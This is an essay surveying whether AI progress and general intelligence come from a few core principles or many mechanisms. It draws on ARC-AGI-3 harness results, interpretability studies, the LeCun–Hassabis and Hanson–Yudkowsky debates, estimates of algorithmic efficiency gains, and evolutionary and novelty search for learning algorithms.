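Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest on the standard harness, at 81.2%, so the choice of harness can affect which model looks most intelligent.

OpenAI had already investigated the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,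 and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra show a similar effect.

A memory can matter more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum effort.

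The model has the same trained parameters on both harnesses, and it scores higher on one because it can remember what it has already worked out. The ability to understand a game is therefore in the network, but the network can't build on what it learns without somewhere to store it. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia might choose sensible moves and still never finish a long game. This fits Yudkowsky's comparison of the mind's subsystems to organs, where losing one can disable the rest.

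Memory is a very general component, though, useful for almost any long task. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because the company hadn't developed them for this benchmark and made them available to all API users. But he noted that models from different developers might not be compared on equal terms if they run with different settings. Krakauer argues more broadly that testing a tool-using model without its tools is like forbidding a literate person to write. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how intelligent the network is by itself.

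GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the games' levels. Some of its success comes from how it represents the games. ARC Prize found that it described the games' rules in a compact symbolic shorthand of its own, which it used to keep track of the game and plan its actions. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomed this as a vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. He also noted that OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works, so outsiders can't tell whether ordinary training was enough to produce the shorthand or whether OpenAI had to encourage it specifically.

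Developers can also do well on these benchmarks by assembling many components around a weaker model. The agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs to solve each puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent keeps files of rules it has confirmed, guesses it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary choices. Some of those choices were only needed to fit a 176-billion-parameter model onto the permitted hardware, so they are better evidence about engineering under tight limits than about intelligence.

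At the other extreme, Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has, scored 36% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. If a model that small can score that well, even a benchmark built to detect general ability partly measures something narrower.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue against using such tests to measure intelligence. They compared scores on earlier ARC benchmarks with LMArena, where people choose between models' answers, and found that the two sometimes ranked models differently. They propose measuring generality as average performance across a range of tasks, without assuming that any single property causes it. In their illustration, one engineer builds a robot to do well at handball, badminton and polo, while another tries to give a robot "athletic intelligence".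 The first can succeed even if athletic intelligence doesn't exist. But someone still has to choose the tasks and how much each one counts, just as users of Legg and Hutter's formula have to choose a language.

### Inside the network

Arithmetic should be a good place to look for a general mechanism, because a short procedure works for numbers of any length. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) examined how several language models do simple sums. It found that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics", a large set of rough rules that each apply to certain numbers, rather than on a general procedure or a memorised list of answers.

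Individual neurons carry out these rules. For example, one neuron in a late layer responds when the answer is between 4 and 6, and makes outputs such as "5" and "005" more likely. Other neurons respond to different ranges or patterns. No single rule is enough to find the answer, but when their effects are added together, the correct answer usually gets the most support. This resembles Minsky's account of the mind as many simple parts working together.

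Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate total and another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. The component for the last digit was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as journal citations, where it helped the model predict the year, which can be calculated from the volume number.

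The researchers also found mechanisms shared between languages. When they asked the network for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used much of the same internal machinery in all three to represent smallness and the idea of an opposite. Separate components handled the language of the answer. So the network had many mechanisms, at least some of which were general enough to work on a wide range of inputs.

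Anthropic's researchers compared their work to biology. Evolution's basic principles are simple, but the organisms it produces are extremely intricate. Similarly, people design fairly simple training algorithms, and the resulting networks contain complicated mechanisms that nobody designed. The comparison supports the idea that a short training recipe can produce a complicated mind.

Both studies examined models from 2024 or earlier and explain only part of what those models do. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The mechanisms that are easiest to trace may also be unusually simple or separate. A widely shared ability could be spread across so much of the network that these methods would miss it.

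### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept "makes absolutely no sense" because human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people are under the illusion that their own intelligence is general. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves.

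The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* also reports the reply from Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system has an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models both come close to this. He found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

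LeCun and his co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that people have general intelligence even in Hassabis's sense. People have limited memory, time and attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On this view, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

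Both sides choose a standard of generality that suits their argument. Hassabis's is too easy to meet if it requires only the capacity to compute anything, because a laptop with unlimited memory and time would have that. The standard should also require a learning procedure that finds the right program from a realistic amount of data. Goldfeder and colleagues' standard is too hard to meet because it counts every possible problem, including the patternless ones that the no-free-lunch theorems cover. Failing to learn those does not make people specialised in any interesting sense.

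Goldfeder and colleagues have a more practical argument for specialisation. A system has finite energy, so the more tasks it must learn, the less it can devote to each. Specialists should therefore outperform generalists, as they often do in nature and in business. But this assumes that learning one task helps little with another. A network that can use the same component for opposites in three languages only has to learn it once. Whether a specialist does better therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common. Chess programs still have an advantage because exploring millions of positions is of little use in most conversations.

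Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as an alternative to general intelligence, but the two are closer than the names suggest. They define it as the ability to learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and to fill gaps in what people can do. They would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's definition. Such a system might produce many specialists, but it would need a very general way of producing them.

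Much of the disagreement comes from using "general" to describe different things. LeCun mainly denies that a finished mind can be good at everything, while Hassabis mainly claims that one architecture can learn almost anything. Both could be right, as AlphaZero illustrates. DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about the systems of the time than this suggests. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and neither man thought that large language models were a path to it. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that LeCun has since argued that real intelligence is what a system does when it doesn't already know the answer. Unfamiliar games without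 instructions are a reasonable test of that, and GPT-6 Astra now plays them more efficiently than most people. LeCun could reply that its developers may have trained it on similar games. Answering him would require knowing what was in the training data as well as the score.

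## Has AI progress come from a few discoveries or many small improvements?

We might expect most AI progress to come from a few discoveries if one principle underlies general intelligence, and mainly from many small improvements if intelligence is a collection of many mechanisms. So far, it has come from both. Two general changes, the transformer and reinforcement learning on reasoning, had very large effects, but they needed a huge amount of learned content to work on. Better data and many small adjustments also contributed a great deal.

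### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Much of the argument depended on how many insights progress requires.

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Better tools should have helped the team improve its tools even faster, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even travelling through time to see modern software would have helped them much. He wrote that most tools also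 need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He thinks of minds similarly. According to AI Impacts, a research project that has summarised his views, he believes the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general.

Yudkowsky gave much more weight to the algorithms that brains run. He thought people underestimate these because we can introspect only on what we know, not on how our neurons store and use it. We have to compare ourselves with chimpanzees to see the algorithms vary. Human brains are only about three times larger than he would expect in a primate of our size, yet people can do vastly more. He described the growth of human knowledge as choppy, with large insights followed by long periods of incremental work. He expected an AI that could rewrite its own algorithms either to stall almost at once or to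 improve explosively.

Hanson also listed conditions under which one competitor would pull far ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design", in which quality depends on a few crucial choices. AI has not looked very lumpy by that test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that the ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the best score rises by 0.55 units a year. That gap equals about four months of progress. But Hanson also noted that leaked information keeps competitors close together, and Google's researchers published the transformer, so everyone could adopt it. The small gap is evidence against one company holding a decisive secret, but we can infer little from it about how many insights the field needed.

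### A general method and a mass of knowledge

Two older projects tested the extreme positions. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, a program that applied one method to every problem. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it couldn't yet carry out that operation, it set a new goal of making the operation possible.

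The program solved logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Its method was general, but it had no way to acquire the knowledge it needed, so people had to describe each problem formally and specify which operations reduced which differences. Harder problems also had far too many sequences of operations to search.

Lenat, who had created EURISKO, took the opposite approach in 1984. His project, Cyc, aimed to build an AI from a vast database of logically connected facts, which his staff wrote largely by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the 2008 debate, lists Cyc among the disagreements that are relatively easy to settle. Hanson thought the approach was promising. Yudkowsky disagreed, comparing knowledge entered this way to "a tape recorder playing back human words" because the program lacked the algorithms that make knowledge useful in a brain.

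Cyc never became a general intelligence, so Yudkowsky was right about the approach. But Hanson and Lenat were right that a capable mind needs a great deal of content. Small models trained on 100 million words learn grammar but hardly any facts about the world, while leading models train on trillions of words. Cyc lacked a general method for learning its content, and the General Problem Solver lacked both the content and a way to learn it, but pre-training supplies both.

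### What developers added after 2017

The table lists the main additions to the language-model recipe, from the transformer to the agents of 2026.

| Addition | What it changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The network relates each token directly to earlier ones | New principle of architecture |
| Large-scale pre-training (from 2020) | Developers used far more parameters, text and compute | More data and compute |
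| New components and optimisers (throughout) | Training became more stable and somewhat more efficient | Adjustments |
| Mixture of experts (from about 2020) | Only part of the network runs on each token | Adjustment |
| Instruction tuning (from 2021) | Models trained on examples of following requests | More data, of a new kind |
| Chinchilla's proportions (2022) | Developers used more text for each parameter | Adjustment, correcting an error |
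| Filtered and rewritten text (throughout) | Models saw less junk and more useful material | Better data |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Reinforcement learning rewarded long chains of reasoning that reached correct answers | New principle for language models |
| Agents (2025–26) | Models gained tools, memory and practice on long tasks | Adjustments and more data |

Even the entries marked as new principles had older parts. Attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, appeared in translation systems in 2014, and the shortcut connections that make deep networks trainable came from image recognition. The transformer combined them and dropped the running memory that earlier language networks relied on. Reinforcement learning is decades older than language models. This reuse of older parts resembles the tinkering that Jacob saw in evolution.

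There are also more adjustments than a short table suggests. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online debate about AI progress, lists some from openly published recipes. They include an optimiser called Muon, which it credits with roughly doubling efficiency, and using a language model to rephrase training texts, which works better than repeating them. Another is a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need a separate model to estimate how well an attempt is going.

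The methods in the table have stayed general. None is a special mechanism for grammar, physics or faces, of the kind Tooby advised engineers to build. But the training material has become more specialised. Sutskever told Patel that AI companies have teams that do nothing but create new environments for reinforcement learning. This is roughly what we would expect if Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about part of the problem.

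### An estimate of sixfold progress a year

Researchers often compare the importance of these changes by how much less compute a newer recipe needs to reach the same performance. A sixfold gain in a year means developers can match last year's model with a sixth of the compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated this rate from public benchmark results. They started with 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken all the same tests, so they fitted one number for each model's capability and one for each benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They then related capability to training compute:

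capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the recipe. To find *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within a generation shared a recipe but differed in compute, so any difference in capability should come from compute alone. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual efficiency gain of:

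e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Because *k* is part of an exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The second Llama generation alone implies a gain of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20 times. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match existing models falls even faster, though the discussion there includes reasons to think its figure is too high.

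This method also attributes the effect of everything except compute to *b*. It can't distinguish the effect of a new architecture from that of cleaner web data, so it measures how fast recipes improve but not whether the improvement comes from one idea or many.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested which improvements mattered by removing them one at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

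They also compared transformers with the LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running memory of what it has read. At small scale, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the transformer, together cut the required compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

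*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier statistical study led by Ho, had found a roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they had not tested.

They answered that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Its lead over the LSTM rose from 7.9 times to 29 times as they set lower target losses. They extended this trend to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. The shares in the table use logarithms because efficiency gains multiply.

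| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of data and parameters | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360× | 100% |

These figures support the idea of a few discoveries, but they depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25% either way. Their total is still about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and data or many minor improvements could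 explain the difference.

The disagreement with Ho and colleagues is partly about an assumption. Their equation treats a better recipe as equally useful at every scale. The 2024 study had considered recipes that change the scaling exponents, but judged the effect negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual assumption with an extreme alternative:

Usual model: capability = A × T

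Alternative: capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Suppose both are 10, so each model gives a capability of 100. If researchers raise A to 1,000, the usual model gives 10,000, while the alternative stays at 100 until T also rises. The paper also suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Researchers with less compute might have found different improvements, so the improvements found so far don't show that all useful discoveries depend on scale.

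### Why the starting point matters

The choice of comparison can greatly change the apparent rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months. He argues that comparisons that recent would hardly inflate the figures, because compute doesn't grow much in that time.

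Different improvements also look important when progress is measured from after the transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. With 10¹⁹ training operations, the newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and the newer model designs by a factor of 3.7.

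In 2019 the training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. By 2025 developers drew on the whole web and trained classifiers to predict which pages would help a model most. So the history looks like one dominant discovery if we start with the LSTM, but like a long effort to improve data if we start in 2019.

Patel and Han's two gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, well short of sixfold. But their models were small, and they studied only pre-training, whereas Ho and colleagues' scores also reflect later training. Data might contribute less in larger models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text along with the good.

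They also warn against judging a design change by efficiency alone. Very large training runs can fail because the numbers inside the network grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. A change that prevents this may be essential in a large model even if it saves no compute in a small one. Measurements like Gundlach and colleagues' can therefore understate the importance of small improvements. Yudkowsky made a similar point about minds, which he thought might fail entirely without one of their subsystems.

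### Reasoning models and Kaplan's figures

Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast as before. Epoch later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the speedup to reasoning models (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026).

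*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, looks at the companies separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The thread suggests that both companies had the same speed-up at different times, from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, although many people credited the later one to AI agents that help with programming. If so, one addition to the recipe caused two of the most visible jumps in the record.

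Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence about the same change in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He explains that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

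| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored lower than both reasoning models. The scores come from different test settings, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes. The exact differences are therefore uncertain, but they are still good evidence that reinforcement learning added abilities that further pre-training had not.

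Kaplan said that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had generally guessed. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong user reports that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

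Kaplan can see his company's records, while Ho and colleagues had to work from public data. If outsiders overestimate a model's compute, they credit compute with gains that came from the recipe. In Ho and colleagues' equation, for example, an estimate three times too high would understate recipe quality by 0.168 × ln 3, or about 0.18 units, which is roughly seven months of progress.

His claim is compatible with most of Gundlach and colleagues' findings, because they measured the efficiency of pre-training up to 2023, whereas he was describing finished models and a later period. The two accounts differ more in what they suggest about the future. Gundlach and colleagues warn that algorithmic progress might slow substantially if compute stopped growing. The Claude figures show that large gains are possible without record-breaking training runs. But 10²⁶ operations is nearly 8,000 times the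 compute in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation for 2023, so the figures don't show that the same algorithms would have worked at a small scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which may make small improvements easier to find.

### Did AI need a new recipe after 2025?

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever divided the history of AI into alternating periods and called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas on modest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped create, was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64.

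The years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling. Companies liked pre-training because they could be fairly sure that more data and compute would produce a better model, whereas research might produce nothing. Sutskever thought this had left the field with more companies than ideas. He expected the text for pre-training to run out, and he didn't believe increasing scale 100 times would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

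He soon corrected the impression that he was forecasting a stall in progress, saying that current methods would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Within a year, leading models had mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Pre-training also kept improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had released for 13 of its models, tested on code from the company's own projects. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The models' measured capabilities did not accelerate nearly as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why.

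As far as developers have disclosed, they achieved all this with pre-training followed by reinforcement learning, plus better tools and memory. If Sutskever meant that they needed a new recipe to make large further gains, he seems to have been wrong. But if Kaplan is right, much of the progress came from better methods rather than more compute, as one would expect in an age of research. That research seems mostly to have improved the existing recipe rather than replaced it.

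The narrower claim, that models generalise much worse than people, is harder to test. GPT-6 Astra usually needs fewer actions than a typical person to complete a new ARC-AGI-3 level, which is evidence against the claim. But models can do this only after training on far more text than anyone could read. A principle that let a machine learn as much from the amount of data a child gets would still be a major discovery.

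### A program without neural networks

A shared recipe might also reflect what companies chose to fund rather than what works. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests a different route on a small scale. Its program, AlexNot, solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

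AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, which makes it a practical relative of Solomonoff's method. It varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones, as evolution does, and uses built-in pattern detectors to guide its search. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger say this is on a par with the three best entries in the 2025 contest at less than a 5,000th of the cost, although those entries faced a different, private set of puzzles.

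The result shows that some reasoning about new problems doesn't require a neural network. It doesn't show that this method leads to general intelligence, since the leading language models score far higher and can do many other things. ARC puzzles also suit the method unusually well. Their rules use a short list of basic concepts, such as counting and movement, and Case and Danger built detectors for such concepts into the program. On Chollet's definition, that built-in knowledge counts against the program's intelligence. A second version rediscovered equations from physics, biology and business data, so the method isn't limited to puzzles, but it works only where a short program can describe the answer.

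Case and Danger don't want researchers to give up neural networks. They combined AlexNot with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, and the two systems together scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. Each evidently solved puzzles that the other missed.

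## Can the recipe be found by automated search instead of human design?

The kind of search that AlexNot uses on puzzles could also be used to find programs that learn, and some researchers expect general intelligence to arrive this way. So far, automated search has improved parts of training recipes, but people have always supplied the starting materials, the tests and much of the structure. Many recent searches rely on language models to suggest changes, so they depend on a recipe that people already found.

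### Evolution as a method

In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019) contrasted two ways to build general AI. In the "manual AI approach", researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and eventually have to fit them all together. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which learns for itself how to produce general AI. Clune thought it would have to search for architectures and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which the resulting systems learn.

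Clune's proposal is consistent with much of what Minsky and Tooby argued. Intelligence may need so many interlocking parts that no team could assemble them by hand, which is a reason to automate the work. Clune's precedent is natural selection, a simple algorithm that led to human intelligence. He thought either human design or automated search could succeed first, and that both were worth pursuing.

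Hannun gives three reasons to invest more in this kind of search. Evolution ran for nearly four billion years, roughly a billion times as long as a child takes to become intelligent, so most of the computation behind a human mind took place before birth. Automation has also worked before, when deep learning replaced hand-specified image features with learned ones. And researchers often can't say why one network design works better than another, which suggests that understanding alone won't produce much more progress.

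Hannun compares four places to start. A designer could specify only a kind of artificial physics and wait for self-copying things to appear, as they did among Agüera y Arcas's random tapes. A meta-evolutionary algorithm starts with things that already copy themselves, but lets the rules of copying, mutation and selection evolve too. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm fixes those rules and evolves only the designs. Machine learning fixes one design and trains it. Extra assumptions save computation, but they may exclude the designs that would have worked. Hannun therefore looks for the starting point S that minimises:

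A(S) + T(S)

Here A is the total size of the assumptions and T is the computation still needed to reach intelligence. Nobody knows either quantity, so the formula describes the trade-off but can't resolve it. Hannun favours meta-evolutionary algorithms, partly because of the timeline of evolution on Earth. Large multicellular organisms appeared about 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed. They were still fairly simple, but human intelligence evolved in much less time after that. They already had DNA and the machinery to decode it, and both kept evolving. Hannun accepts that relying on the history of one planet may be a major flaw. He also reports that evolutionary algorithms had contributed little to leading AI systems by 2021.

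### Searching without a target

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that scoring progress towards a goal can stop a search from reaching it, because the steps on the way to an ambitious goal often don't resemble it. Their argument would apply to the obvious way to search for intelligence, which is to score each design by how intelligent it is.

Researchers tested automated search with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network controlled the robot, which could sense nearby walls but not see the whole maze. An evolutionary algorithm copied and mutated these networks. In one version, it favoured networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. The hard maze had a dead end near the goal but separated from it by a wall. Robots that entered the dead end scored well, so the algorithm discarded robots that had started on the longer route to the goal and were still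 further away. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes such a maze as a metaphor for search in general, not a path-planning problem.

The other version, novelty search, ignored the goal and favoured networks whose robots finished where few earlier robots had. Once many robots had finished in the dead end, the search stopped favouring networks that led there and favoured those that led elsewhere. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 3 and selecting networks at random solved it in 4.

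Later experiments with harder mazes gave similar results. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), rewarding closeness to the goal failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from the recent trend, succeeded in 67.

Visitors to Stanley's website Picbreeder bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting, and one line of descent led to a skull. When researchers gave an algorithm the finished skull as its target, typical runs of 30,000 generations produced nothing close to it, because the skull's ancestors had not looked like skulls. Intelligence was not a target of natural selection either. The fish that first swallowed air in stagnant pools were not trying to become land animals. In an earlier paper, *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for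 Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) linked their method to attempts to reproduce open-ended evolution, in which new forms keep appearing without a final goal.

But a maze suits novelty search, because a robot that keeps reaching new places inside closed walls will eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could wander away indefinitely, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. The researchers also chose to define novelty by where the robot stopped. If they had counted every difference in how its wheels turned, most of the novelty would have been useless. An open-ended search therefore needs an inductive bias, as a learner does, and nobody knows how to describe possible minds so that a search for new ones leads to intelligent ones.

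### Will people write the learning algorithm?

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves. He compares the human genome to the code for training a system and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, so engineers take the place of evolution. He points out that people who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics and tested their ideas, rather than breeding flying machines over many generations.

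Byrnes thinks automated search works best for programs that need little compute to run and are extremely complicated. A program that recognises trucks in photographs can run thousands of times a second and must capture many details of shape and colour. He thinks learning algorithms are less suited to search because they can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rest on simple principles, such as that something seen once will probably appear again. This is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson, since people wrote the learning algorithms in all of Sutton's examples.

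Slow trials limit how much a search can discover. Suppose each candidate needs three months to show how well it learns, and a laboratory can test 100 at once. It could complete 40 rounds in ten years. Picking the best of 100 supplies at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits of design, so the total is:

40 rounds × 6.6 bits ≈ 270 bits

That is about as much information as 50 words of English. Byrnes guesses that specifying the layout of the neocortex's regions would take hundreds or a few thousand bits. A search on this scale might therefore settle the details of a design made by people, but it could hardly produce a long program from nothing.

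Byrnes also expects a speed penalty. If a network needs to sort a list but its architecture can only multiply matrices, it must sort in a roundabout way, whereas a programmer would use an ordinary sorting routine. He thinks the penalty could be many factors of ten. One commenter replied that researchers could choose a flexible architecture suited to their chips, and guessed that it would run almost any useful algorithm with much less than a tenfold slowdown.

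Another commenter objected that researchers had already used search to invent learning algorithms. In a 2021 study, Co-Reyes and colleagues searched for a rule to train reinforcement learning agents and found temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each prediction using the one after it. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied at most 104 bits, and people had to add perhaps thousands of lines of code. The researchers had also deliberately made their search language broad enough to express existing algorithms.

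The language model GPT-3 is a harder case for Byrnes. It could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, using a procedure that nobody had written. Byrnes answered that it was flexibly combining ideas it already had. He argued that to learn linear algebra, a system has to build new ideas on top of other new ideas, which requires changing its weights. A commenter suggested that the system could write to an external memory instead.

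GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 favour the commenter. The model worked out unfamiliar games without changing its weights, and did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. A game requires less new knowledge than a branch of mathematics, so Byrnes could still be right about larger subjects. But training produced a useful learner that no engineer designed, which his argument had made seem unlikely.

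### What search has found

AutoML-Zero, described by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google in 2020, came closest to starting from nothing. It built learning programs out of basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers and multiplying matrices, changed them at random and kept those that learned best. On small image-recognition tasks, it assembled a simple neural network together with gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to lower the loss. Its best program was 84.1% accurate, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by people. But people had known the main ideas it found for decades, and much larger hand-designed networks were already far better at recognising images.

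In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind reported a stronger result in *Nature*. They searched for the rule that a reinforcement learning agent uses to improve. A separate network implemented the rule by examining the agent's experience and setting targets for its actions and predictions. Many agents learned to play games using the rule, and the researchers adjusted the network so that the agents earned more reward. The rule they obtained from 57 Atari games beat the hand-designed rules they compared it with on those games. It also worked well on games not used in the search, and searching across more varied environments produced a better rule.

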